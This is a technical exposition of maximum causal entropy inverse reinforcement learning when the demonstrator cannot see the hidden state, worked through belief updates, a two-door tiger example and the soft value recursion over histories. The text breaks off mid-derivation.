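# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning under partial observability

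## Inferring rewards when the state is hidden

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals of a decision-maker, such as a driver, doctor, animal or robot, from a record of its behaviour and a model of its surroundings. The output is a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number for how much the decision-maker gains from it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function written by a programmer and finds behaviour that earns a high reward. Below, the *demonstrator* is the decision-maker whose behaviour is recorded, and the *learner* is the researcher or algorithm that infers the reward.

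Some people want such rewards to build machines. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, give the example of a telephone dialogue system. Its designers can count speech recognition errors, but those counts don't determine how to weigh a successful call against a failed one or how much to penalize extra questions, so experts tune the reward by hand until the system behaves as intended. Others want to predict or advise people. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters. The model was fitted to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

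Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the demonstrator knows the true state of the world, which is often false. A doctor, for example, sees symptoms and test results but not the illness itself. Stuart Russell's original 1998 statement of the problem, which Choi and Kim quote, listed the demonstrator's sensory inputs among the things the learner needs, but much of the later work dropped them by assuming that the demonstrator sees everything.

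*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Among all the ways of acting that match the demonstrator's average behaviour, the method picks the one whose actions are most random given what the demonstrator knew when acting. It is well suited to problems with hidden state because what the demonstrator knew is an explicit part of the model, and the learner can set it to something less than the full state.

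### Markov decision processes and features

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a sequence of decisions with uncertain results. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a number of steps $T$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state at step $t$. Many authors also multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below one to keep the total finite when the process never ends, but this is unnecessary with a short, fixed number of steps.

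Given the reward, one finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a Q_t(s,a),\qquad Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ now and acting well afterwards, and $V_t(s)$ is the value of the best action.

The learner does not have $r$. A table with a separate unknown for every state and action would be hopelessly large in most problems, so the usual move is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are known measurements of states and actions:

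$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)=\theta_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(s,a).$$

The only remaining unknowns are the weights $\theta$. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a car mechanic who can test or replace parts. Each action has a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a time requirement. A conscientious mechanic puts the weight on the owner's cost, an overbooked one on time and a less honest one on profit. The learner has to infer from the repair log which kind of mechanic made the repairs.

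When the reward is linear in $\phi$, a policy's expected total reward is $\theta$ times its feature expectation, the expected total of $\phi$ along a trajectory. So any policy with the same feature expectation as the demonstrator has the same expected total reward, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to imitate an expert without first determining the expert's reward. The learner can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectation by averaging over the recorded runs.

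### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. A reward belongs to this set if no other action ever has a higher $Q$ than the demonstrator's. This condition is a list of inequalities, which infinitely many rewards satisfy. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them because it makes every policy optimal, and doubling any nonzero solution gives another solution.

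Reward shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Suppose a traveller gets 5 extra points on entering a certain town and loses 5 on leaving it. Any trip that starts and ends elsewhere earns the same total as before, so the best route stays the same even though the reward functions differ. The same holds for any function of the state whose value is added on arrival and subtracted on departure.

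Matching feature expectations does not by itself determine a policy. Real demonstrators make mistakes, so usually no optimal policy reproduces the demonstrators' feature expectations, while a great many partly random policies do, as Ziebart and colleagues point out. The learner needs some rule for choosing among these policies.

### The fully observed maximum causal entropy model

The principle of maximum entropy, which goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes in 1957, selects the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the known facts. Entropy measures how uncommitted a distribution is. It is the average negative log probability of an outcome, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

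For sequences of actions one has to decide which entropy to use. Causal entropy scores each action given only what the demonstrator has learned by the time of acting:

$$H(A\,\|\,S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Ordinary conditional entropy would condition each action on the whole sequence of states, including states that come later. Entropy over entire trajectories goes wrong in another way. It also counts the randomness of the world, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that maximising it builds in a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. (When the state is hidden, observations take the place of $S$.)

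The learner's problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; H(A\,\|\,S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{record}}\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

with the action probabilities in each state adding up to one. No reward appears anywhere in this. It enters through the standard method for constrained problems, which attaches a multiplier $\theta_k$ to each feature constraint and adds the weighted violations to the objective. For fixed multipliers the recorded side is a constant, so what remains is to maximise

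$$H(A\,\|\,S)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This is the objective of an agent that receives the reward $\theta\cdot\phi$ plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The multipliers $\theta$ are the reward weights.

Solving it goes backwards, as before. At the last step the policy has to maximise $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,[\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)]$. Setting the derivative to zero makes $\pi(a\mid s)$ proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a))$, and putting that back in gives a maximum of $\log\sum_a\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a))$. At earlier steps the expected value of the next state joins the immediate reward. The complete solution is

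$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V_t(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q_t(s,a),$$

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)\big),$$

with $V_{T+1}=0$. Set beside the ordinary recursion, the only change is a log-sum-exp where the maximum used to be. Gleave and Toyer call it a soft maximum, and $V$ and $Q$ are accordingly the soft values.

If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the soft value is $\log(e+1)\approx1.31$, a little above the value of the better action, and the demonstrator takes the better action 73 percent of the time. If they are worth 10 and 0, the soft value is almost exactly 10 and the demonstrator takes the better action more than 99.99 percent of the time. Doubling the reward therefore no longer leaves behaviour unchanged, and larger reward differences indicate a more consistent demonstrator.

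The mathematical case for the model does not depend on reading the randomness as error. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum causal entropy policy minimizes the worst-case log loss over all true policies with the given feature expectation. Log loss is a standard penalty for putting low probability on what happens. Economists derived the same formula in a different way. Rawat and Rust explain that in dynamic discrete choice, the decision-maker always picks the best action but also responds to factors that the researcher, who plays the learner's role, cannot observe. If those factors follow an extreme value distribution, the researcher's missing information makes the choices look random, with exactly the softmax probabilities above.

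How much of the ambiguity survives? *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a deterministic demonstrator shows only which action is best, whereas a soft policy also shows by how much. That removes the scaling freedom and leaves shaping. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a count: with $n$ states and $k$ actions, a policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and a reward table has $nk$. One number per state is missing. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out every reward compatible with a soft policy in the discounted setting. With the entropy bonus at weight one, they are

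$$r_f(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s'),$$

where $f$ is any function of the state (subject to a mild technical condition). The function $f$ turns out to be the soft value itself, so to choose a reward is to choose a value for every state.

More data of the same kind does not help, because all these rewards give the record the same likelihood, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the start and dynamics are fixed, the rewards can otherwise differ only in situations that the policy never reaches. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that different data can determine the reward up to a constant, if it comes from demonstrators who share that reward but face suitably different dynamics or discount the future differently.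 Using a short list of features also reduces the ambiguity, since a shaping term matters only if the features can express it.

### Hidden states and the belief update

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the demonstrator cannot see the state directly. After taking action $a$ and reaching state $s'$, the demonstrator receives an observation $o$ with probability $P(o\mid s',a)$. The model also needs a starting distribution over states. Rewards still depend on the true state. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Spaan (2012) distinguishes two limitations of observations: several states may produce the same observation, as when a robot stands in one of many identical corridors, and one state may produce different observations, as when the robot's camera mistakes one face for another.

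When the state is hidden, a single observation is a poor basis for choosing an action, and the demonstrator does better to use the whole history of observations received and actions taken. The number of possible histories grows quickly, so that with 3 actions and 4 observations there are 12 after one step and nearly 250,000 after five. The belief summarizes the history more compactly as the probability $b(s)$ of each hidden state given that history.

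Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, derive its update from Bayes' rule. Suppose the belief is $b$, the demonstrator takes action $a$ and then receives $o$. The new probability of state $s'$ is

$$b'(s')=P(s'\mid b,a,o)=\frac{P(o\mid s',a,b)\,P(s'\mid a,b)}{P(o\mid a,b)}.$$

Once $s'$ and $a$ are fixed, the old belief has no bearing on the observation, so the first factor on top is just $P(o\mid s',a)$. The second factor adds up all the ways of getting to $s'$, each weighted by the old belief. This gives

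$$b'(s')=\frac{P(o\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}.$$

The denominator sums the numerator over all $s'$ so that the new probabilities add to one. Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, split the calculation into two steps. The prediction step applies the dynamics to the old belief, and the correction step reweights the result by how likely the observation is in each state.

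A small corridor example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both the prediction and correction steps. Four cells stand in a row, and the third is a goal that the robot recognises on arrival. The other three look alike, and the robot starts with probability 1/3 on each. It tries to move east, which works 90 percent of the time and otherwise sends it west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays where it is. Prediction gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells. The robot does not see the goal, so correction sets the third probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, these three probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, although nothing it saw distinguishes that cell from the other two.

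The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that two histories that lead to the same belief support the same predictions about the state and everything that follows. One can therefore treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observed MDP, whose reward is the expected reward $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$, and soft values carry over to it. This assumes that the demonstrator starts from the right probabilities and updates them correctly, which is hard for a person to do.

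### Who sees what

The phrase "partial observability" covers three different problems in this literature, and they call for different remedies.

This section mainly concerns a demonstrator who cannot see the full state. A mechanic, for example, knows that the engine will not start but not which part has failed. The log lists every test, its result and every repair, so the learner has the same observations the mechanic had. If the final invoice names the broken part, the learner also has access to the true state throughout, but it must not use that information to explain the mechanic's earlier choices, since the mechanic did not have it when making them.

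In other cases, the demonstrator knows the full state but the learner observes the demonstrator imperfectly, as when a lorry blocks a roadside camera's view of a car. The driver's policy is then an ordinary MDP policy, and the uncertainty comes from the recording.

The demonstrator and the learner may also have different information. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. Fitting the fully observed model to this one decision implies that B is better than A for everyone, by $\log 3\approx1.1$ units of reward, and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time, when in fact every doctor chose correctly. Benac and colleagues note that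 one can't tell from the data alone whether the doctors made mistakes or the dataset is missing something they used, so the choice depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors. They distinguish this problem from partial observability, in which neither the demonstrator nor the learner sees the missing part of the state. *Task-guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) also addresses a difference in information between expert and learner, and uses causal entropy to measure how likely the expert's demonstrations are.

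### The two-door example

Most of the theory can be worked by hand on one small problem. A tiger is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and the demonstrator does not know which. At step one the demonstrator may listen or open either door, and opening a door ends the problem. Listening produces a sound that comes from the tiger's side 85 percent of the time, after which the demonstrator must open a door. The reward for a run is a weighted sum of three features, which count the times the demonstrator listens, opens the safe door and opens the tiger's door. Their weights are −0.5, 2 and −4, respectively.

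This is a simplified version of a standard test problem, which software documentation on R-universe credits to a 1994 paper by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman. In the form that Kaelbling and colleagues use, opening a door gives a reward of +10 or −100, and listening gives −1. The tiger moves to a random door each time the demonstrator opens one, so the game can go on forever. Rewards that far apart would make a soft policy nearly deterministic, so this version uses smaller ones.

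A learner that assumes the demonstrator can see the tiger would badly misinterpret the demonstrator's behavior. The sound is worthless to someone who can see the tiger, so giving up reward to hear it would look like a mistake or a preference for listening. A demonstrator who always trusts the sound will open the tiger's door in 15 percent of the runs, which would look like a lack of concern about being mauled.

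The belief in this problem is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. Suppose the sound comes from the left. The correction multiplies 0.5 by 0.85 for the left door, giving 0.425, and 0.5 by 0.15 for the right door, giving 0.075. The two add up to 0.5, which is the chance of hearing the tiger on the left at all, and so

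$$b'(\text{left})=\frac{0.85\times0.5}{0.85\times0.5+0.15\times0.5}=\frac{0.425}{0.5}=0.85.$$

A sound from the right gives 0.15 by the same arithmetic. The demonstrator can therefore hold only three beliefs when choosing: 0.5 before listening, and 0.85 or 0.15 after.

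## Conditioning actions on observations instead of states

The solution of the fully observed model is a policy $\pi_t(a\mid s)$. The demonstrator in the two-door problem cannot follow such a policy because it does not know where the tiger is. Its actions can depend only on what it has observed and done so far.

Write $o_t$ for the observation that arrives just before action $a_t$, and $h_t=(o_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})$ for the history at that moment. In the two-door problem $o_1$ is empty and $o_2$ is the sound, if the demonstrator listened. The probability of the actions *causally conditioned* on the observations is

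$$P(A\,\|\,O)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t-1}).$$

The double bar distinguishes this probability from the ordinary conditional probability $P(A\mid O)$, in which every factor is conditioned on the full sequence $o_{1:T}$, including observations that arrive after the action. The notation comes from the theory of directed information, which measures how one sequence influences another over time. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the theory to Hans Marko.

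The causal entropy is the expected negative logarithm of this probability, and it splits into one term per action:

$$H(A\,\|\,O)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(A\,\|\,O)\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(A_t\mid O_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip has 0.693 nats.

The causal entropy $H(A\,\|\,O)$ can be read as the log wealth that a gambler cannot win by betting on the demonstrator's actions. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2009) considers a gambler who bets on a series of horse races and receives a tip before each one. Here, the demonstrator's next action corresponds to the winning horse, and the observations correspond to the tips. If there are $m$ possible actions and the odds are fair, the gambler's log wealth can grow by at most $T\log m-H(A\,\|\,O)$ on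 average. Higher causal entropy therefore lowers the most the gambler can expect to gain, even if the gambler sees everything the demonstrator sees.

### Summing out the hidden states

A complete run also contains the hidden states. Its probability is

$$P(s,o,a)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,P(o_t\mid s_t,a_{t-1})\,P(a_t\mid h_t),$$

where the first state comes from the starting distribution. No state appears in the factors $P(a_t\mid h_t)$. When one adds up over all possible state sequences, these factors therefore come out in front of the sum:

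$$P(o,a)=\underbrace{\prod_t P(a_t\mid h_t)}_{P(A\,\|\,O)}\;\underbrace{\sum_{s_{1:T}}\prod_t P(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,P(o_t\mid s_t,a_{t-1})}_{\text{environment}}.$$

The learner does not know the first part, the policy, but can calculate the second, the environment's response to the actions. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe the whole approach as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Chen and Ziebart (2013), in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, swap the roles, taking the policy as known and estimating the environment.

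The environment part is itself a product of one-step predictions,

$$P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=\sum_{s'}P(o_{t+1}\mid s',a_t)\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s),$$

and each of these is the denominator of the belief update. The belief $b_t$ does not depend on the policy. Given the history, the policy factors are the same for every state sequence, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. The learner needs this, because it is about to search over policies and the environment part has to stay fixed while it does so. The cancellation fails if the demonstrator has private information. A mechanic who smells burning, when the log has no column for smells, will choose tests that hint at the fault, and the chance of each test result will then depend on how the mechanic uses the smell.

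The features need the same treatment. Since the demonstrator's reward depends on the hidden state, replace each feature with its average under the belief:

$$\bar\phi(h_t,a_t)=\sum_s b_t(s)\,\phi(s,a_t).$$

For any policy that acts on the history, the expected total of $\bar\phi$ equals the expected total of $\phi$. Nothing hidden is left in the problem, and it has the same form as the fully observed one:

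| Fully observed model | Model with hidden states |
|---|---|
| state $s_t$ | history $h_t$ |
| dynamics $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ | observation dynamics $P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$ |
| features $\phi(s_t,a_t)$ | expected features $\bar\phi(h_t,a_t)$ |
| causal entropy $H(A\,\|\,S)$ | causal entropy $H(A\,\|\,O)$ |

The new process is Markov because the next history is the current one with an action and an observation appended. The drawback is the large number of possible histories.

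In the two-door problem, the demonstrator has a choice at only three histories, and the expected counts at those histories are the only information about the tiger that the learner needs. At the start, opening either door has an expected count of 0.5 for the safe door and 0.5 for the tiger's, so with weights of 2 and −4 it is worth −1. Listening has a reward of −0.5 and is followed by a sound from the left or right with equal probability. After a sound from the left, opening the right door has expected counts of 0.85 and 0.15 and is worth 1.1, while opening the left door is worth −3.1. After a sound from the right, the counts and values for the two doors are swapped.

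### The optimisation problem

Ziebart and colleagues set up the hidden-state problem for diagnosis, as in the mechanic example. The hidden state is a network of variables that influence one another and change over time, partly because of the actions. Earlier actions also determine which variables the demonstrator gets to see. The learner chooses the probabilities $P(a_t\mid h_t)$ to solve

$$\max\;H(A\,\|\,O)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\bar\phi(h_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{record}}\Big[\sum_t\bar\phi(h_t,a_t)\Big],$$

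with the action probabilities adding up to one after every history and the observation dynamics held fixed. The multipliers on the feature constraints are the reward weights $\theta$, as before, and the solution has the same soft-value form with histories in place of states.

The problem is convex when the variable is the product $P(A\,\|\,O)$ itself, as in the formulation by Ziebart and colleagues. Tsur and colleagues note that the set of causally conditioned distributions is a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. Expected features are linear in $P(A\,\|\,O)$ and the causal entropy is concave in it, so any local maximum is a global one. Gleave and Toyer warn that the fully observed version is not convex in general because they vary the separate action probabilities, which the expectations multiply together. Convexity in $P(A\,\|\,O)$ relies on a policy that can use the full history. Policies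 with limited memory generally do not form a convex set, which causes much of the difficulty discussed in later sections.

### The log-loss guarantee

The fully observed model minimises the worst-case log loss, and the model with observations inherits this property. Imagine a game in which the learner announces a forecast $Q(A\,\|\,O)$ of the demonstrator's actions. An adversary then picks the demonstrator's true policy $P$, which may be any policy on histories that has the recorded feature expectation. The learner wants to solve

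$$\min_{Q}\;\max_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[-\log Q(A\,\|\,O)\big],$$

and the best forecast is the maximum causal entropy policy. (The theorem in the 2010 paper lacks the minus sign.)

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof for ordinary maximum entropy, and the same argument works here. Let $P^*$ be the maximum causal entropy policy. From the soft-value form,

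$$\log P^*(A\,\|\,O)=\sum_t\Big(\theta\cdot\bar\phi(h_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,a_t\big]-V_t(h_t)\Big).$$

Now average this over the runs of any policy the adversary might have picked. All of these policies face the same observation dynamics, so each expected $V_{t+1}$ cancels against the $-V_{t+1}$ of the following step, and only the first $V_1$ is left. If $c$ is the recorded feature expectation, the learner's expected loss is

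$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_1(h_1)\big]-\theta\cdot c.$$

The learner's expected log loss is therefore the same whichever policy $P$ the adversary chooses, and setting $P=P^*$ shows that this loss is the causal entropy of $P^*$. No other forecast does better in the worst case, because the adversary can always choose $P^*$, and no forecast of $P^*$ has a lower expected log loss than $P^*$ itself.

Suppose a demonstrator always listens and then opens the safe door in 71 percent of runs. It must trust the sound 80 percent of the time on average, since $0.15+0.7\times0.8=0.71$. The features don't show whether it trusts left and right sounds equally. The maximum causal entropy forecast is that it trusts each 80 percent of the time. The expected loss of this forecast is 0.50 nats if the demonstrator does so. The loss is the same if the demonstrator always trusts a left sound and trusts a right one 60 percent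 of the time. A forecast of 90 percent for left and 70 percent for right would lose only 0.40 nats against this second demonstrator, but 0.67 nats against one that always trusts a right sound and trusts a left one 60 percent of the time.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The learner knows the true observation dynamics.
- The demonstrator acts on the observations in the model and on nothing else about the hidden state.
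- Some policy achieves the recorded feature expectation.
- The solution gives every action a positive probability, which Ziebart and colleagues assume for simplicity.

A very consistent demonstrator can break the last two. Someone who always trusts the sound will open the safe door in 85 percent of runs on average. No policy can do better, and the soft policy would need infinitely large weights to do as well. In ten runs this person might well open the safe door nine times, a rate that no policy can match on average. Computing both sides of the constraint with the same model helps, because each of these runs then counts as 0.85 of a safe door wherever the tiger was. The learner can also accept a small mismatch in the features, which Chen and Ziebart show is equivalent to penalising large weights.

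How much the worst case should matter is debatable. Grünwald and Dawid decline to advocate the principle and point out that all minimax methods have problems. The theorem is also about predicting actions, and it does not reduce the ambiguity of the reward.

### Why later observations have to stay out

Ordinary conditional entropy, $H(A\mid O)$, is the standard choice in statistics when the side information is available from the start. It is never larger than the causal entropy. Its term for action $t$ conditions on everything in the causal term plus the later observations, and extra information cannot increase entropy on average. A conservation law that Tsur and colleagues credit to James Massey gives the size of the gap:

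$$H(A\,\|\,O)-H(A\mid O)=\sum_t I(A_{1:t-1};O_t\mid O_{1:t-1}).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. The gap therefore measures how much the actions affect what the demonstrator observes next. It is zero for a passive spectator. At the other extreme, a typist hits keys at random and sees each letter appear on the screen. The full screen leaves no uncertainty about what the typist typed, although every keystroke was random when it happened.

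Gathering information has the same effect. Suppose the two-door demonstrator listens half the time and otherwise opens a door at random, and always trusts the sound it hears. The causal entropy is 1.04 nats, all from the first decision. The conditional entropy is only 0.35 nats, because hearing a sound at step two reveals that the demonstrator listened at step one. The 0.69-nat difference is the entropy of the choice between listening and not listening, which is the choice most important for a learner to recover in a problem about hidden information.

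Ziebart and colleagues work out what goes wrong when a learner fits the conditional model anyway and then averages over the future. In their fully observed setting, the value of an action's consequences becomes

$$\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Non-causal maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning treats the demonstrator as if it could choose the next state, with a penalty for choosing an unlikely one. It assigns a value of 9.3 to a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0, although the expected value is 5. If histories replaced states, the demonstrator would be treated as choosing its own observations, such as which sound it hears.

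Maximising entropy over entire trajectories is biased towards risky actions. According to *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024), the solution also might not split into a policy and the given dynamics, in which case no demonstrator could carry it out.

Some experimental evidence also favors causal conditioning. Ziebart and colleagues simulated three players chasing and avoiding one another on a four-by-four grid, with six different sets of goals and abilities. The causal model consistently predicted the players' moves better than the conditional model did. The players could see the whole grid, so the experiment tested only causal conditioning, not hidden states.

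### Sensor noise counted as choice

The remaining alternative is to keep $H(A\,\|\,S)$, the entropy of the fully observed model, even though the demonstrator cannot see the states. This respects the order of time. It is always at least as large as $H(A\,\|\,O)$, for the following reason. The demonstrator acts on its history, so once the history is known, the states say nothing more about its next action:

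$$H(A_t\mid O_{1:t},A_{1:t-1})=H(A_t\mid S_{1:t},O_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}).$$

Dropping the observations from the right-hand side can only increase the entropy, so

$$H(A_t\mid O_{1:t},A_{1:t-1})\le H(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}).$$

Adding up over $t$ gives $H(A\,\|\,O)\le H(A\,\|\,S)$. The difference is

$$H(A\,\|\,S)-H(A\,\|\,O)=\sum_t I(O_{1:t};A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}),$$

which is the information that flows from observations to actions when the states are already known. Given the states and actions, the only thing still random about an observation is the noise in the sensor. So the gap is sensor noise that has found its way into the demonstrator's behaviour, and $H(A\,\|\,S)$ counts it as random choice.

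Take the rule "listen, and after a sound, open the other door". Given the sound, there is nothing random about this, and $H(A\,\|\,O)=0$. Given the tiger's position, the demonstrator opens the safe door with probability 0.85 and the tiger's door with probability 0.15, so

$$H(A\,\|\,S)=-0.85\log0.85-0.15\log0.15\approx0.423\text{ nats}.$$

A perfectly consistent demonstrator looks undecided because its ears are unreliable.

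The gap depends on noise in the observations, not on uncertainty about the state. The corridor robot from the previous section often cannot tell which cell it is in, because three of its four cells look alike. But each cell always produces the same observation, so a full record of the states determines everything the robot saw, and the two entropies are equal.

When the demonstrator does see the state, conditioning on it is harmless. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) does so for policies that depend on the state directly. It matters more in the work of Djeumou and colleagues, who use state conditioning for POMDPs. Their 2021 paper defines causal entropy through $P(A_t\mid S_t)$, and Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, keep this definition. Their policy $\sigma(a\mid o)$ does act on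 observations, but the entropy is that of

$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_o P(o\mid s)\,\sigma(a\mid o),$$

in which the sensor noise has been averaged into the action probabilities. They call it "causal entropy in POMDPs", but it is not the quantity that Ziebart and colleagues maximise. Giving the policy some memory reduces the problem without removing it. The state then becomes a pair of hidden state and memory state, so noise that the memory has already stored no longer counts as choice, but noise in the latest observation still does.

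For the choice of door after the sound, with weights of 2 and −4, the two objectives lead to different policies. If the demonstrator trusts the sound with probability $p$, it finds the safe door with probability $q=0.15+0.7p$, and its expected reward is $6q-4$. Let $\eta(x)$ be the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability $x$. The objective based on observations is $6q-4+\eta(p)$, which is highest at $p=0.985$. The objective based on states is $6q-4+\eta(q)$, which would be highest at $q=0.998$. Because the sensor limits $q to 0.85$, the best available policy is $p=1$, which means always trusting the sound. The state-based objective still counts 0.423 nats of entropy for this policy, all of it from sensor noise.

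The same thing can happen with noise that carries no information about the state. Suppose a lamp between the doors flashes red or green at random, regardless of where the tiger is. If a demonstrator always opens the left door on red and the right door on green, $H(A\,\|\,S)$ is 0.693 nats, the same as for a demonstrator who picks a door at random, while $H(A\,\|\,O)$ is zero because the lamp's color determines the action.

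For a learner, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose the demonstrator trusts the sound 98.5 percent of the time. The model based on observations recovers the true difference of 6 between the two doors' weights, but the model based on states estimates it at $\log(q/(1-q))\approx1.66$ because it treats most visits to the tiger as indifference. If the demonstrator always trusts the sound, any difference of 1.73 or more fits equally well.

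Djeumou and colleagues want to allow for experts who know more than the learner, possibly the full state, and $H(A\,\|\,S)$ is the right entropy for an expert who sees the state. It also depends only on how often each state-action pair occurs, so the expression for it does not grow with the number of histories, and their algorithm relies on this to handle large problems. But the log-loss guarantee for $H(A\,\|\,O)$ does not carry over. $H(A\,\|\,S)$ measures the expected loss of a forecaster who can see the tiger but cannot hear the sound, whereas a learner with a log of observations usually has only the sounds.

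## The soft value recursion over histories and beliefs

A learner must compute the policy implied by candidate weights $\theta$ before it can compare them with the recorded behavior. A recursion like the one for visible states solves this forward problem. The derivation starts from histories and arrives at beliefs.

### Deriving the recursion over histories

Write $\pi(a\mid h)$ for the probability of action $a$ after history $h$, and $c$ for the recorded feature expectation. Attach the multipliers $\theta$ to the feature constraints and one further multiplier $\mu_h$ to the requirement that the action probabilities after $h$ add up to one. The Lagrangian is

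$$\Lambda=H(A\,\|\,O)+\theta\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\bar\phi(h_t,a_t)\Big]-c\Big)+\sum_h\mu_h\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)-1\Big).$$

Now change a single probability $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$. Nothing before $h_t$ is affected. The rewards and entropies from $h_t$ onwards change in proportion to $\rho(h_t)$, the probability of reaching $h_t$ at all. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\rho(h_t)\Big(Q_t(h_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)-1\Big)+\mu_{h_t}=0,$$

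where $Q_t$ collects the immediate reward and everything expected later:

$$Q_t(h_t,a_t)=\theta\cdot\bar\phi(h_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{\tau>t}\big(\theta\cdot\bar\phi(h_\tau,a_\tau)-\log\pi(a_\tau\mid h_\tau)\big)\,\Big|\,h_t,a_t\Big].$$

Gleave and Toyer carry out this differentiation term by term for visible states, and nothing in it depends on what the conditioning variable is. Divide by $\rho(h_t)$ and put everything that does not involve the action into one number, $V_t(h_t)=1-\mu_{h_t}/\rho(h_t)$. Then

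$$\pi(a_t\mid h_t)=\exp\big(Q_t(h_t,a_t)-V_t(h_t)\big).$$

The soft value $V_t(h_t)$ first appears as the constant that makes these probabilities add up to one, so it must equal $\log\sum_a\exp Q_t(h_t,a)$.

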